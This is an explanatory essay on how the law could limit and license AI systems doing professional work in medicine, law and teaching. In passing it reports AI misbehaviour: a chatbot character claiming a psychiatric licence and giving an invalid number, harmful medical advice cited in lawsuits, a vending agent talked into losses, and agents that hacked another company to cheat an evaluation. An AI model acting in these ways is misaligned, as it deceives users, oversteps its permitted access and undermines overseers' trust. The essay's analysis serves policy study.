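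These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply in August 2026 for most listed uses, but in June 2026 the EU adopted amendments that set the later dates in the table. European medical device law already covers diagnostic software, but a school that buys an AI marking system this month will not get the Act's high-risk protections for another year.

Gardhouse and colleagues explain that agents fit the Act badly even once it applies in full, because its high-risk category depends on intended use and an agent that can do almost anything is hard to classify. In draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission treated a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider rules out high-risk uses consistently across its instructions, contracts and terms. If the final guidelines keep this position, providers would lose the easiest way to avoid the category, since a disclaimer would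 not be enough if their other materials pointed to high-risk uses.

The accuracy rule also fits poorly. It works for software that sorts images, where each answer is right or wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast this with an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where efficiency, fairness and local priorities conflict and no single decision is correct. Much professional work is like this, including answering the tenant who asked Ben whether to accept two extra weeks.

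Companies that build the most powerful general models have separate duties, which they can meet by following a voluntary code of practice. The code requires them always to assess the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but not the risk of bad medical or legal advice.

### Liability for defects in Europe

When regulation fails to prevent harm, an injured person can sue. The EU's new Product Liability Directive settles a long argument by defining software as a product. The definition covers AI systems, whether they run on a phone or in the cloud. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date.

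The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a court may consider how the product learns after sale. A company cannot avoid liability by showing that the software was sound when sold if a later update under its control caused the harm.

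Proof is usually the hard part of a case about AI because the company holds the evidence. The directive lets courts order disclosure and presume a defect if the company refuses. Courts can also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. Mr Lane could claim for a coma that followed a wrong dose. A European client who lost a strong case because a chatbot misstated a deadline would normally get nothing under the directive, and neither would a pupil whom an AI tutor had taught badly. Most harm in law and teaching is of that kind, so the reform does much more for patients than for clients or pupils.

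### Product or service in American courts

American states usually apply strict liability to products, while service providers are liable only for negligence. Courts have also hesitated to treat information as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopaedia strictly liable after readers who relied on it ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The court suggested, however, that software might be different.

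New Jersey judges used a software scoring system to help decide which defendants to release before trial. After a man released under it was accused of murder, the victim's mother sued the foundation behind the system. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that the system was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because its recommendations were information and guidance.

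Courts have been more receptive when the fault lies in how software works. In 2022 another appeals court revived a suit against Cerner, whose hospital software had set a surgeon's order for continuous oxygen monitoring to start the next morning. The patient suffered brain damage overnight. Her family could point to the default setting behind the delay and to a better design that would have avoided it.

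In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida applied a similar distinction to generative AI. A mother had sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had been using the company's chatbots. She alleged that one of them had posed as a licensed psychotherapist. The judge allowed product claims to go ahead where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas and expression in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury tested that distinction. It would be hard to apply in a case about professional advice, because the words themselves cause the harm.

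In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. But claimants may still have to argue about carelessness even when something is classed as a product. Most states apply the reasonable-alternative test that came up in Nippon's case, and it looks a lot like negligence.

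Device law can even block lawsuits. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that FDA premarket approval bars most state-law claims about a device's design. Clearance through the less strict 510(k) process generally doesn't bar them, so the most strictly reviewed devices are the hardest to sue over.

### Where the product approach strains

A claim under product law requires a defect, and a system may judge a case poorly without being defective. In its trial, LumineticsCore missed about 13 of every 100 patients who had the disease. Suppose a patient it missed loses her sight. She will struggle to show that the system was defective if it performed as its maker had declared. In a malpractice claim against a doctor who misread the same photograph, a court would ask whether a competent doctor would have seen the disease. In a product claim, the court usually looks at the design behind thousands of decisions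 rather than at the individual decision.

An agent makes this harder, because its errors may lie in a series of choices that each looked acceptable. Gardhouse and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Anthropic had its AI model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and took orders competently, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who talked it into them. These mistakes didn't come from a broken line of code. An agent in a clinic might similarly agree too readily to a patient's request for a stronger painkiller.

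Behaviour also depends on where the agent works and who talks to it. After Anthropic improved the models and added oversight tools, including a second agent as "CEO", the shop did much better in the company's own offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A test before sale would have given different results in each building. Under the AI Act, a company that adapts a system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. The original developer must help with documents and testing access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for such a use.

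Device law is also hard to apply to a system with many uses. A hospital might want one model to summarise records, interpret lab results, adjust doses and counsel patients. Each of these can be a separate intended use, and the 510(k) process limits how many an applicant can seek at a time, as the hospital association complained. Bressman proposes licensing such systems somewhat as states license clinicians, with competency tests and continuing oversight.

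A company can avoid much of this by making its agent narrower. UpDoc's dosing logic is fixed, its clinicians set the limits, and the app locks when a patient raises something unfamiliar. The FDA could review it because it does so little on its own. A developer cannot do this if it wants to sell an agent that handles whatever the patient brings up.

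## Setting the limits of what an AI agent may do

UpDoc's maker chose a narrow job for its insulin app, and the FDA reviewed the app against that choice. Under an occupational approach, lawmakers or a licensing board would set the limits in a scope of practice, as they do for paralegals. So far, laws and proposals for AI have set limits in three ways. Some reserve a professional title, some reserve particular tasks, and one proposal limits how many steps an agent may take before a human intervenes.

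### Reserving titles

In California, an unlicensed person commits a crime by using words or letters that imply a licence to practise medicine. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extended such rules to companies that develop or deploy AI systems. They may not use the protected terms in a system's advertising or "functionality", which presumably includes what a chatbot writes. They also may not imply that a licensed human is giving the advice. The boards that license health professionals enforce the law and can seek an injunction, and each use of a banned term is a separate violation. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory*.

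A title rule is fairly easy to enforce, because an investigator can ask the chatbot about its qualifications. Pennsylvania did this under its ordinary medical licensing law. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator opened a free account on Character.AI, a site where people create AI characters and chat with them. He chose "Emilie", whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry", and wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The character mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked about a licence, it claimed to have one in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid number. By mid-April, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

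The state sued on 1 May 2026 and said it was seeking a preliminary injunction. The case may never produce a ruling, because the company was in bankruptcy proceedings by October. Forty attorneys general then filed a notice in those proceedings, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They were concerned, among other things, that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors' access.

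A month after one company was sued, White (2026) reported in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* that chatbot characters on five other sites gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when a reporter prompted them.

Title rules don't stop an AI from giving the same advice under a humbler name. If "Emilie" had called itself a wellness guide and carried out the same assessment, California's law would probably not apply. Many users also know they are talking to software, whatever it calls itself. *To protect consumers, regulate AI chatbots*, a student opinion piece in Politics at NYU, argues that few people take ChatGPT for anything but technology. Graciela Dela Torre knew she was consulting a chatbot when she asked about her lawyer, so a title rule would not have helped her.

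### Reserving tasks

A task rule covers the work, whatever the system is called. In November 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed seven American states with bans. The laws differ more than the word "ban" suggests. Most of the details below come from *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), and the fines come from Newsday.

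| State | What the law restricts | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Nevada | Products that claim to provide mental health treatment, with fines of up to $10,000 and $15,000 | Adopted in 2025 |
| Vermont | Companies that offer mental health services no professional provides | 17 June 2026 |
| Tennessee | AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals | 1 July 2026 |
| Maine | Offering AI therapy without a licensed professional | 29 July 2026 |
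| Colorado | What therapists may let AI do and, for everyone else, what they may claim about an AI system | 12 August 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Therapy that no licensed professional conducts, and AI making treatment decisions | 1 January 2027 |

Tennessee's law is in effect a title rule, while Vermont's is a task rule. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), a company may not offer mental health services to the public unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of an approved study. These services include clinical reassurance in response to distress. The state's attorney general and private parties can enforce the rule. The act's definition of a professional includes unlicensed psychotherapists, so Vermont reserves the work for humans in the role, not only for licence holders.

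The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) sorts a therapist's work into three tiers. AI may help with the first two, which are administrative support, such as scheduling and billing, and "supplementary support", such as keeping notes, tracking progress and collecting intake questionnaires. In both, the therapist must review its output. In the third tier, AI may hold a therapeutic conversation with a client only if the therapist takes part in real time, and reading the transcript afterwards does not count. This requirement resembles the old American one that a teaching assistant work beside the teacher.

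These limits bind therapists. A company that sells an app directly to the public faces only a broad title rule, which bars it from suggesting that its system is equivalent to a licensed therapist, that the system provides psychotherapy, or that users' data has the same protection as a therapist's files. So an app that talks to a depressed person with no therapist involved faces fewer limits than a therapist who uses AI in that person's treatment.

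Colorado also exempts coaching, journaling, mood monitoring and similar wellness tools if they clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care and don't diagnose or treat disorders. It is hard to say which apps qualify. Newsday reports that Earkick at first avoided calling its chatbot a therapist, then adopted the word after users put it in their reviews. A company representative called Illinois's law "very muddy", and Earkick had not limited access there.

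Limits are even harder to set for general chatbots. Vermont's definition of therapeutic communication depends on whether someone intends an interaction to diagnose or treat. Nobody offers ChatGPT as a mental health service, but a user who tells it he hasn't been able to sleep since his divorce will get sympathy and suggestions.

School districts have reserved tasks by controlling who may use AI. On 2 September 2026 New York City banned pupils up to eighth grade from using AI tools themselves during the coming school year. The ban covers nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's enrolment, according to *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026). High schools may use a few approved tools. The same day Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI on its devices for all of its roughly 378,000 pupils, according to *America's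 Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026).

New York had proposed a subtler scheme in March. It sorted uses of AI into traffic-light categories, put almost all pupil use in yellow and left those decisions to teachers. After a backlash, the schools chancellor admitted that the draft "missed the mark". A ban is cruder, but parents can tell whether a school is following it.

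Los Angeles enforces its limit with software that blocks generative AI on pupils' district laptops and tablets, according to LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use in a surprise to school board* (2026). Pupils can still use chatbots on personal devices, as Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future*. The ban therefore stops use that a teacher could have watched but not use at home. Los Angeles and New York City had both blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and were backing away from those bans by the following August.

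### Information or advice

Every task rule for a profession must define where information ends and advice begins. "A landlord must give 14 days' notice" is information, but "Yours gave you ten, so don't move out" is advice because it applies the law to one person's facts. A book can only give information, since its author doesn't know the reader. A chatbot can move from information to advice as soon as the user mentions her own notice, even if she never asks for an opinion.

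The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) would bar a chatbot's proprietor from letting it give any "substantive" response that would be unauthorised practice if it came from a human, according to *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026). This goes further than a title rule, although the bill's name refers to chatbots "impersonating certain licensed professionals". The bill covers law and a long list of other licensed professions. A proprietor is whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not a developer that merely licenses the technology to others. If Ms Ortiz's firm put a chatbot on its website, the firm would be liable for such responses, and the company behind the model might not be.

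Users could sue for actual damages, and for their legal costs if the violation was wilful. According to the law firm Dechert (2026), a notice telling users they are talking to AI would not protect the proprietor. Proprietors would still have to display the notice, in letters at least as large as the largest other text on the site, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*.

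The main objection to the bill is that it relies on an existing but unclear distinction between lawful information and prohibited legal advice. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argues that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends. That is true of human advice too, but a human adviser decides case by case, while a chatbot's proprietor has to decide in advance for every conversation. A careful company would probably block far more than the law required.

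The bill reached its third reading in the Senate on 4 March 2026. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows it going to the Rules Committee on 5 June, and it was still there in early September. If it doesn't pass before the 2025–26 session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Meanwhile, Nippon Life's complaint (2026) is testing the old laws in court with three claims against OpenAI: interference with a contract, unlicensed practice of law and abuse of process. OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026), and it was still pending on 9 October. Part of the dispute is about intent. OpenAI argues that a system that predicts words cannot knowingly induce anyone to break a contract. Nippon replies that OpenAI itself formed the intent through the way it trained the model.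 Nippon also cites scholars who find that AI agents show behaviour the law associates with intent, such as persisting and adapting without human correction.

Two lawsuits against OpenAI make similar claims about ChatGPT's medical advice. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reported the first in July. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reported that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued in California in October, alleging that ChatGPT practised medicine when it designed a schedule for tapering off the drug that kept her alive.

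The old laws on unauthorised practice fit these cases only loosely. Kalish traces Illinois's rule to *Robb v. Smith*, an 1841 case in which the state's Supreme Court rejected a brief that an unlicensed agent had signed for a client. The court wrote that the limit protected clients "against the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Dela Torre, by contrast, signed her own papers. Kalish also cites two studies that found AI-flagged writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers, so a ruling for Nippon could affect many people who would otherwise have no help. Under unauthorised practice law, a developer also learns what the limit was only afterwards, from a judgment.

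### Limiting autonomy

Unlike a chatbot, an agent takes many steps in a row, and rules based on titles or tasks do not address this. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes capping the number of steps. A developer or deployer would give a regulator a list of the actions the agent may take on its own, the longest sequence it may carry out before a human intervenes, and evidence that shorter sequences have been safe. At the cap, the agent would have to stop or consult a person.

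Osogami argues that because humans write the list of permitted actions, they can leave out anything dangerous in itself, but a series of harmless actions can still end badly. Ideally a regulator would judge each action in its circumstances, as a nurse does, but an agent working in the open world observes too little of its circumstances for anyone to define which are unsafe. Its actions are easy to record, so Osogami suggests letting an agent take *T* actions if experience shows that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk. The count could include only actions that affect the outside world, such as sending an email, and leave out the agent's internal reasoning.

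Proving that all shorter sequences are safe is difficult. An agent with ten permitted actions can produce 100,000 different five-step sequences and a million six-step ones, so a developer could test only a sample. Osogami also leaves open how to make an agent stop reliably and offers no solution for several agents whose actions combine by chance.

Osogami's concern is human extinction, but the idea also applies to professional work. The 14-day check on home health aides already limits how long they can work between checks. An AI agent could handle thousands of calls in 14 days, so it makes more sense to limit software by the number of actions it takes.

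A cap on how many steps an agent may take before a human checks its work would catch the kind of drift that hurt Claude's vending business, where no single sale was a disaster. It would miss harm done in one step, such as a single answer that gives a harmful tapering schedule for an epilepsy drug. It also fails if the human checking the work can't judge it. Dela Torre, for example, approved and filed every motion herself.

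### Enforcing a limit inside the system

The strongest way to enforce a limit is to leave out the tool an agent would need to exceed it. If an agent's software has no connection to the court's filing system, it can't file a motion. Likewise, an agent without access to other clients' files can't reveal them. Designers can also narrow a tool, for example by letting the agent send email only to the person who contacted the firm.

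Advice can't be removed this way, because an agent gives it in the same words it uses for everything else. The designer has to rely on refusal rules, set through training, instructions or a second program that screens each reply, and any of these can miss a case. Hand-off rules send the conversation to a person when a stated condition arises, as UpDoc's lock does when a patient reports a symptom outside the doctor's plan. Logs are needed to check whether the other limits held, though they prevent nothing themselves.

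Osogami suggests that an agent could count its own actions and shut down when it reaches a cap. A counter in the surrounding software seems safer because the model's output can't change it, provided the software is secure. Kalish recounts an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that the agents had been "hyperfocused" on their goal and had acted to "cheat the evaluation".

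A human aide, by contrast, knows her limits and can explain them. If a nurse asks Rosa whether she may change a wound dressing, the answer helps the nurse predict what Rosa will do. Rosa will also recognise that some tasks are out of bounds even if nobody has listed them. Asking a chatbot the same question is a much weaker check, because its answer is another output that may be wrong, as it was when "Emilie" answered yes to the question about a licence.

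Software does have an advantage over a worker at the end of a long shift. The nursing home worker who used a lift without training could reach the controls, and a resident was waiting. An agent can't use a tool it doesn't have, even under that kind of pressure.

### A scope for a law firm's first contacts

Suppose Ms Ortiz's firm, which represents tenants, wants an agent to answer people who write in through its website. The scope below uses Colorado's tiers and the limits that already apply to paralegals.

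| Task | May the agent do it? | It hands over to a person when |
|---|---|---|
| Say that it is an AI system, and give opening hours and areas of law | Yes | The tenant asks for a human |
| Take the names of tenant and landlord and check them against the firm's client list | Yes | Either name matches |
| Book an appointment | Yes | Nothing is free before a deadline she has mentioned |
| Take her story and copies of her papers | Only after the name check is clear | She mentions violence, a lockout or a court date within seven days |
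| Explain the law in general | Only by sending text that Ms Ortiz has approved | She asks how it applies to her |
| Explain the fee agreement | Only the standard terms | She wants a change, or asks whether to sign |
| Summarise the matter for a lawyer | Only with the full transcript attached | Her dates or documents conflict |
| Assess her case or recommend what to do | No | She asks for either |
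| Accept or turn away a client, or set a fee | No | She asks whether the firm will act for her |
| Contact the landlord or the court | No, and it has no tool for this | She asks it to |

The name check comes before the story because, if the firm already represents the landlord, hearing the tenant's side could force it to stop representing him. The firm would also add a cap, perhaps 30 replies or two emails, after which someone must read the log before the agent continues. Those numbers are guesses that the firm would adjust with experience.

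On Sunday at 11 pm, Mrs Novak writes that her landlord wants her out and she has a hearing on Wednesday. The agent tells her that it is software, takes both names and finds no match. The court date triggers an alert to the lawyer on call. While she waits, Mrs Novak types, "He only gave me four days. Is that even legal?" The agent sends her the approved page on notice periods and forwards her question to the lawyer word for word, but does not tell her whether the notice is valid.

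Choosing an approved page for a tenant may go beyond giving information, even if the page itself looks like plain information. If the agent picks the paragraph on unpaid rent because of what Mrs Novak has said, it has begun to apply the law to her. California's paralegals are not even allowed to select a legal document for a member of the public. A cautious firm would avoid the problem by sending every tenant the same leaflet, which would be less useful.

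Applying the triggers also takes judgement. Mrs Novak might have written "I see the judge midweek" without giving a date. If the agent had missed the hint and booked her for Thursday, she would have lost her home even though the agent had done only a permitted task. An alert is useless if nobody reads it, so the scope must specify who is on call and how quickly they must answer.

### Whether an intended use statement does the same job

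A developer selling the same agent as a product might state that it "collects information from prospective clients for review by a lawyer and does not give legal advice". That sentence covers much of the table. Buyers can see from it what the product is for, and a regulator can hold the developer to it.

The company's statement leaves out the conditions and triggers that decide whether Mrs Novak comes to harm: the order of the name check, the hearing on Wednesday and the lawyer on call. The firm, which runs the agent day to day, could add them, but the statement binds the company, not the firm. The company can also rewrite its statement, as Nippon alleges OpenAI did with ChatGPT's terms. A scope set by a court or a licensing board would stay the same until that body changed it.

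There is almost no gap for a narrow product such as UpDoc, because its maker could foresee nearly everything the app would have to handle. An agent that answers whatever people write to a law firm needs rules for situations its developer never described.

Some legislators use both approaches. Vermont lets a therapist use FDA-cleared software, provided a professional prescribes or recommends it. Colorado exempts products whose FDA intended use includes behavioural health interventions, but only if they don't diagnose or treat mental health disorders. On that wording, the exemption would exclude an app that the FDA had cleared to treat depression but cover one with a milder purpose. Vermont's version is more sensible, because it relies on the FDA's judgement of the product and leaves a professional to decide whether it suits the patient.

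## What a licence would attach to: the system, the company or the task

Vermont's therapy law keeps a professional between the AI product and the patient. Other proposals would license the AI work directly, so they must settle who or what would hold the licence. The answer is easy for a doctor, because the state examines her before she may practise, and a medical board can make her explain her decision and suspend her if something goes wrong. With an AI agent, the software makes the decision, but one company builds it and a clinic or another company may deploy it.

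Suppose an AI agent at a rural clinic renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. Mrs Duarte, who takes the blood pressure drug lisinopril, mentions that her lips swelled up on Sunday and were back to normal on Monday. Lisinopril occasionally causes swelling that can spread to the throat and block breathing, so a doctor who heard this should stop the drug. The agent renews it for three months. If a doctor had done that, the medical board could ask her how she had interpreted the swelling, then send her for more training or suspend her.

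### The system as licence holder

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues, JAMA Internal Medicine, 2025) proposed licensing the AI system itself. Congress was then considering the Healthy Technology Act, which would let AI prescribe medicines without human sign-off. A resolution at the AMA describes the bill as covering only FDA-approved AI. Bressman and colleagues thought independent practice might still be a stretch, but language models were already supporting diagnosis and treatment with little oversight.

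*From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) argues against regulating AI under device law, partly because device review assumes a fixed algorithm that the FDA can check once. Developers keep adjusting generative models, and a change plan agreed in advance cannot list every change. Professional licensing already handles practitioners who change over a career, mainly by retesting them and following up complaints.

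Bressman and colleagues took nurse practitioners and physician assistants as their model. Both can diagnose and prescribe under licences of their own, but many states require them to work with a doctor under a written agreement. Penn LDI sets out how each stage of a clinician's career would translate:

1. The developer applies for a licence for its base model, which must pass "AI national board examinations" in the skills it claims.
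2. The system works under supervision in an accredited hospital or clinic, as a junior doctor does in residency.
3. The licence defines which functions the system may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. It also comes with guidance on how a clinician should supervise each function.
4. Each hospital's AI committee decides which of those functions to allow locally, much as it decides which operations a surgeon may perform there. It can withdraw a single function or switch the system off.
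5. Every year the system retakes updated tests, and the board reviews reports on its clinical performance.
6. A "digital board" receives complaints. It can put the system on probation, order a patch, or suspend or revoke the licence, and it keeps a public database of disciplined systems.

Ideally, a new federal board would oversee licensing. The FDA could keep its review before release, which would spare developers from applying to 50 states, and state medical boards could handle discipline. In *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, Trang (2025) quotes a hospital system's chief medical information officer, who said the idea arose when it did because of pressure to get these tools into people's hands as quickly as possible.

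Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called the proposal "a clever thought experiment" in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial the journal ran alongside the article. They expected that a central regulator would still have to check each model for specific harms before release. They wondered whether anyone could build boards that know AI as well as medical boards know medicine.

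Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist, objected to the exams in a Medscape article that appears on the Awesome Capital blog as *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026). He said a model can do exceedingly well on one test and fail badly on another, so examiners need new tests rather than adapted human ones. A board exam can be short because someone who correctly answers forty questions about heart disease can usually recognise it in a patient who describes it vaguely. A model's score is weaker evidence of that ability. Bressman himself told Medscape that the framework was not a step-by-step guide. He thought stronger oversight after release was perhaps its most important element, and he did not consider such oversight a strength of the FDA.

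If Mrs Duarte's agent held such a licence, a digital board could examine it more thoroughly than any board can examine a doctor. It could run the agent on a thousand invented patients who mention swelling, count how often it renews the drug, and then order a patch for every copy. Getting an explanation would be harder, since the agent's own account might not match how it reached the decision. Suspension would deter the developer, by cutting off its income, rather than the agent, so the board would really be disciplining a company.

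### A licence for one setting

The base model was also only part of what treated Mrs Duarte. The clinic's instructions, the records the agent could open and its tools all shaped what it did. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (JAMA, April 2026), by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, would therefore tie the licence to a place. Its opening, which Hodges (2026) reposted, defines autonomous clinical AI as agents that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case.

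Bergman described to Penn LDI how a system might qualify to provide primary care at a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its doctors. It would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and on any relevant specialist exams. Human doctors only need to pass. The system would then see a set number of patients at the centre while human clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would get a licence for defined work there. The licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe without a clinician. It would need renewing every year or two.

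Congress would have to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department, fund it through developers' fees and make its certification binding on the states. Bergman would have states set rules on scope, supervision and enforcement rather than judge clinical competence. Similarly, he says the voluntary pre-release review of powerful AI models in a recent White House order covers the model, while the clinical risk lies in how somebody deploys it.

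Claude's vending business supports him, since the same system did well in one building and badly in another. But licensing by setting is more burdensome. The centres that most need the agent have the fewest clinicians to review its cases, so people elsewhere would have to review them during the supervised period. A developer with 500 clinics might also need 500 licences, unless the office accepted results from one clinic as evidence about similar ones.

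The proposal makes it easier to get an explanation for a decision while the agent is on trial than after it is licensed. If a clinician had reviewed Mrs Duarte's renewal during the supervised period, a board could ask that clinician about the swelling. Once the agent was licensed for such work, it could handle a renewal without anyone reading the conversation, so the board might have no clinician to ask.

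### The company as licence holder

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, would license the company instead. Its model bill for state legislatures, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), creates a new type of health care provider called an "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider", which is "a corporate or legal entity" that operates a clinical AI service. The institute argues that states can regulate the service, as they regulate medical practice, but shouldn't regulate the code.

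Under version 2.0, published in August 2026, whether a company needs a licence depends on how independently its AI acts and how serious the patient's condition is. Each licence carries an autonomy level.

| Patient's condition | AI suggests, a person decides | AI acts, a clinician can intervene | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | No licence needed | L2 if it orders tests, drugs or devices, otherwise none | L3 |
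| Chronic or non-critical | No licence needed | L2 | L3 |
| Critical or time-sensitive | L1 if people rely on it in place of clinical judgement | L2 | L3 |

AI that only provides information never needs a licence. The L0 level is for exempt companies that want a licence so they can bill separately for their service. L0 is a certification, while the other levels are true licences because operating without one would be unlawful.

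At L2 and L3, the AI could order tests and prescribe any drug within its approved scope except controlled substances, such as opioids. Insurers could not refuse to cover a medically necessary service solely because a licensed AI company provided it. The Cicero Institute presents licensing as a way to bring AI into the regulated system, in place of consumer apps that nobody oversees.

Each licence also has a class. Class B is for software that the FDA has already cleared or approved, and class C is for therapy, coaching and monitoring that start from an existing diagnosis. Class A covers services that don't rely on the FDA. It rests on the theory that care is a professional service even when software provides it, and that states can therefore regulate it. But the bill doesn't authorise anything that federal law expressly prohibits, so a class A licence probably wouldn't protect a company if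 the FDA decided that the software behind its service was an unapproved device.

The grid also depends on someone sorting patients into the right row, and an autonomous agent has to do that itself. The bill classifies a condition by how the patient presents at the time, so a company would not be in breach if chest pain that reasonably sounded like indigestion turned out to be a heart attack. That is fair, and doctors get similar leeway. But in a nursing home, a nurse decides whether a resident is stable enough before handing a task to an aide, whereas the bill lets an L3 agent decide whether a patient is within its own limits.

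### The provisional licence and the 90-day rule

Under Cicero's bill, a new company normally starts with a two-year provisional licence, though it can apply to finish early. During that time the state may limit where the company works, how many patients it takes and which conditions it treats, and may require a doctor to review a set number of cases. The service must do at least as well as a reasonably careful human in the same field to qualify for a full licence. The state agency writes and publishes the benchmarks, and it may accept accreditation by an outside body. A company can also petition to move from L2 to L3 based on its safety data.

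The limits on place and patient numbers have a wide exception. A company may treat anyone in the state who is severely or terminally ill, or who cannot see a suitable human clinician in reasonable time, if the patient consents and a doctor provides a referral or attestation. These patients may benefit most, but a mistake could also hurt them most.

The state has 30 days to tell an applicant what is missing from its application, and after that the application counts as complete. It then has 90 days to grant or refuse the licence, or 120 if the company's data collection needs a full ethics review. If the state misses the deadline, the company can get a provisional licence automatically by swearing that it meets the requirements on insurance, safety and reporting. This licence lasts for 90 days or until the state decides, whichever comes first.

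The deadline is meant to stop officials from blocking an application by ignoring it, but 90 days is short. The FDA took 85 days to review UpDoc, a much simpler system, and a new state office would have about the same time to assess an agent that diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. One state's decision could also affect others, because a company with an unrestricted licence in one state would generally get one in another without repeating the provisional period, unless the second state found the first state's rules materially less protective, or the company had a disciplinary case pending or wanted wider powers.

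Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither bill passed, according to *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), in the physician Azra Bihorac's newsletter Nonalgorithmic. The Iowa General Assembly's *House Study Bill 766* has the same classes, autonomy levels and 90-day rule as Cicero's August version. Under the Iowa bill, an eleven-member board of autonomous medical practice would have issued the licences, whereas in the August version the board only advises and the director of the state's licensing agency decides. The Iowa bill would also have required a licence for advisory AI only when a condition was both critical and time-sensitive, while the August version requires one when the condition is either.

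The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among state legislators, has posted a draft *Clinical AI Services Act* that is almost identical to the August version. It becomes official ALEC policy only if a task force and then the board of directors approve it. Cicero had started the year with a version called the *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026). On 25 September it posted version 2.1, which keeps the two-year provisional licence and the 90-day rule. Bihorac expects more legislatures to consider AI licensing in 2027.

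### Who could explain the renewal under a company licence

Under the August version, the state could discipline the company much as it would a doctor, with a reprimand, probation, fines, or suspension or loss of the licence. It could also subpoena witnesses and documents. Each company would have to name an official who certifies its filings. At L2 and L3 it would also have to name a medical director, a licensed doctor who oversees the service's scope, safety protocols and rules for handing patients to a human. The bill requires criminal background checks on the official, the medical director and anyone who owns a tenth of the company.

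So the state would have people to question about Mrs Duarte. But the medical director never dealt with her, and under the bill, holding the post does not count as practising medicine on individual patients. He could say whether the company's protocol listed swelling as a reason to stop the drug, but not why the agent ignored it.

The bill is meant to fill this gap by requiring a company to keep a snapshot of every version of its system for two years, including the weights and the instructions it runs on, so that auditors can replay a patient's case. A replay could show whether the agent makes the same mistake again. But the rule does not cover any part that the company cannot access, and the bill gives another firm's general-purpose language model as an example. If Mrs Duarte's agent runs on one, the auditors will be able to see its instructions but not the model.

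Licensing a company also means suspending the old ban on corporations practising medicine. Many states have this ban, partly to stop owners from overriding a doctor's judgement for profit, and Illinois has a similar one for law. Cicero's bill waives the ban for licensed AI services and replaces it with a duty of loyalty to the patient. The company may not show advertisements during a consultation. If its AI recommends an affiliated pharmacy far more often than is usual in the region, the state may presume unlawful steering, and the company has to justify the pattern. An auditor can count recommendations across thousands of conversations, which would be much harder with a doctor's informal advice.

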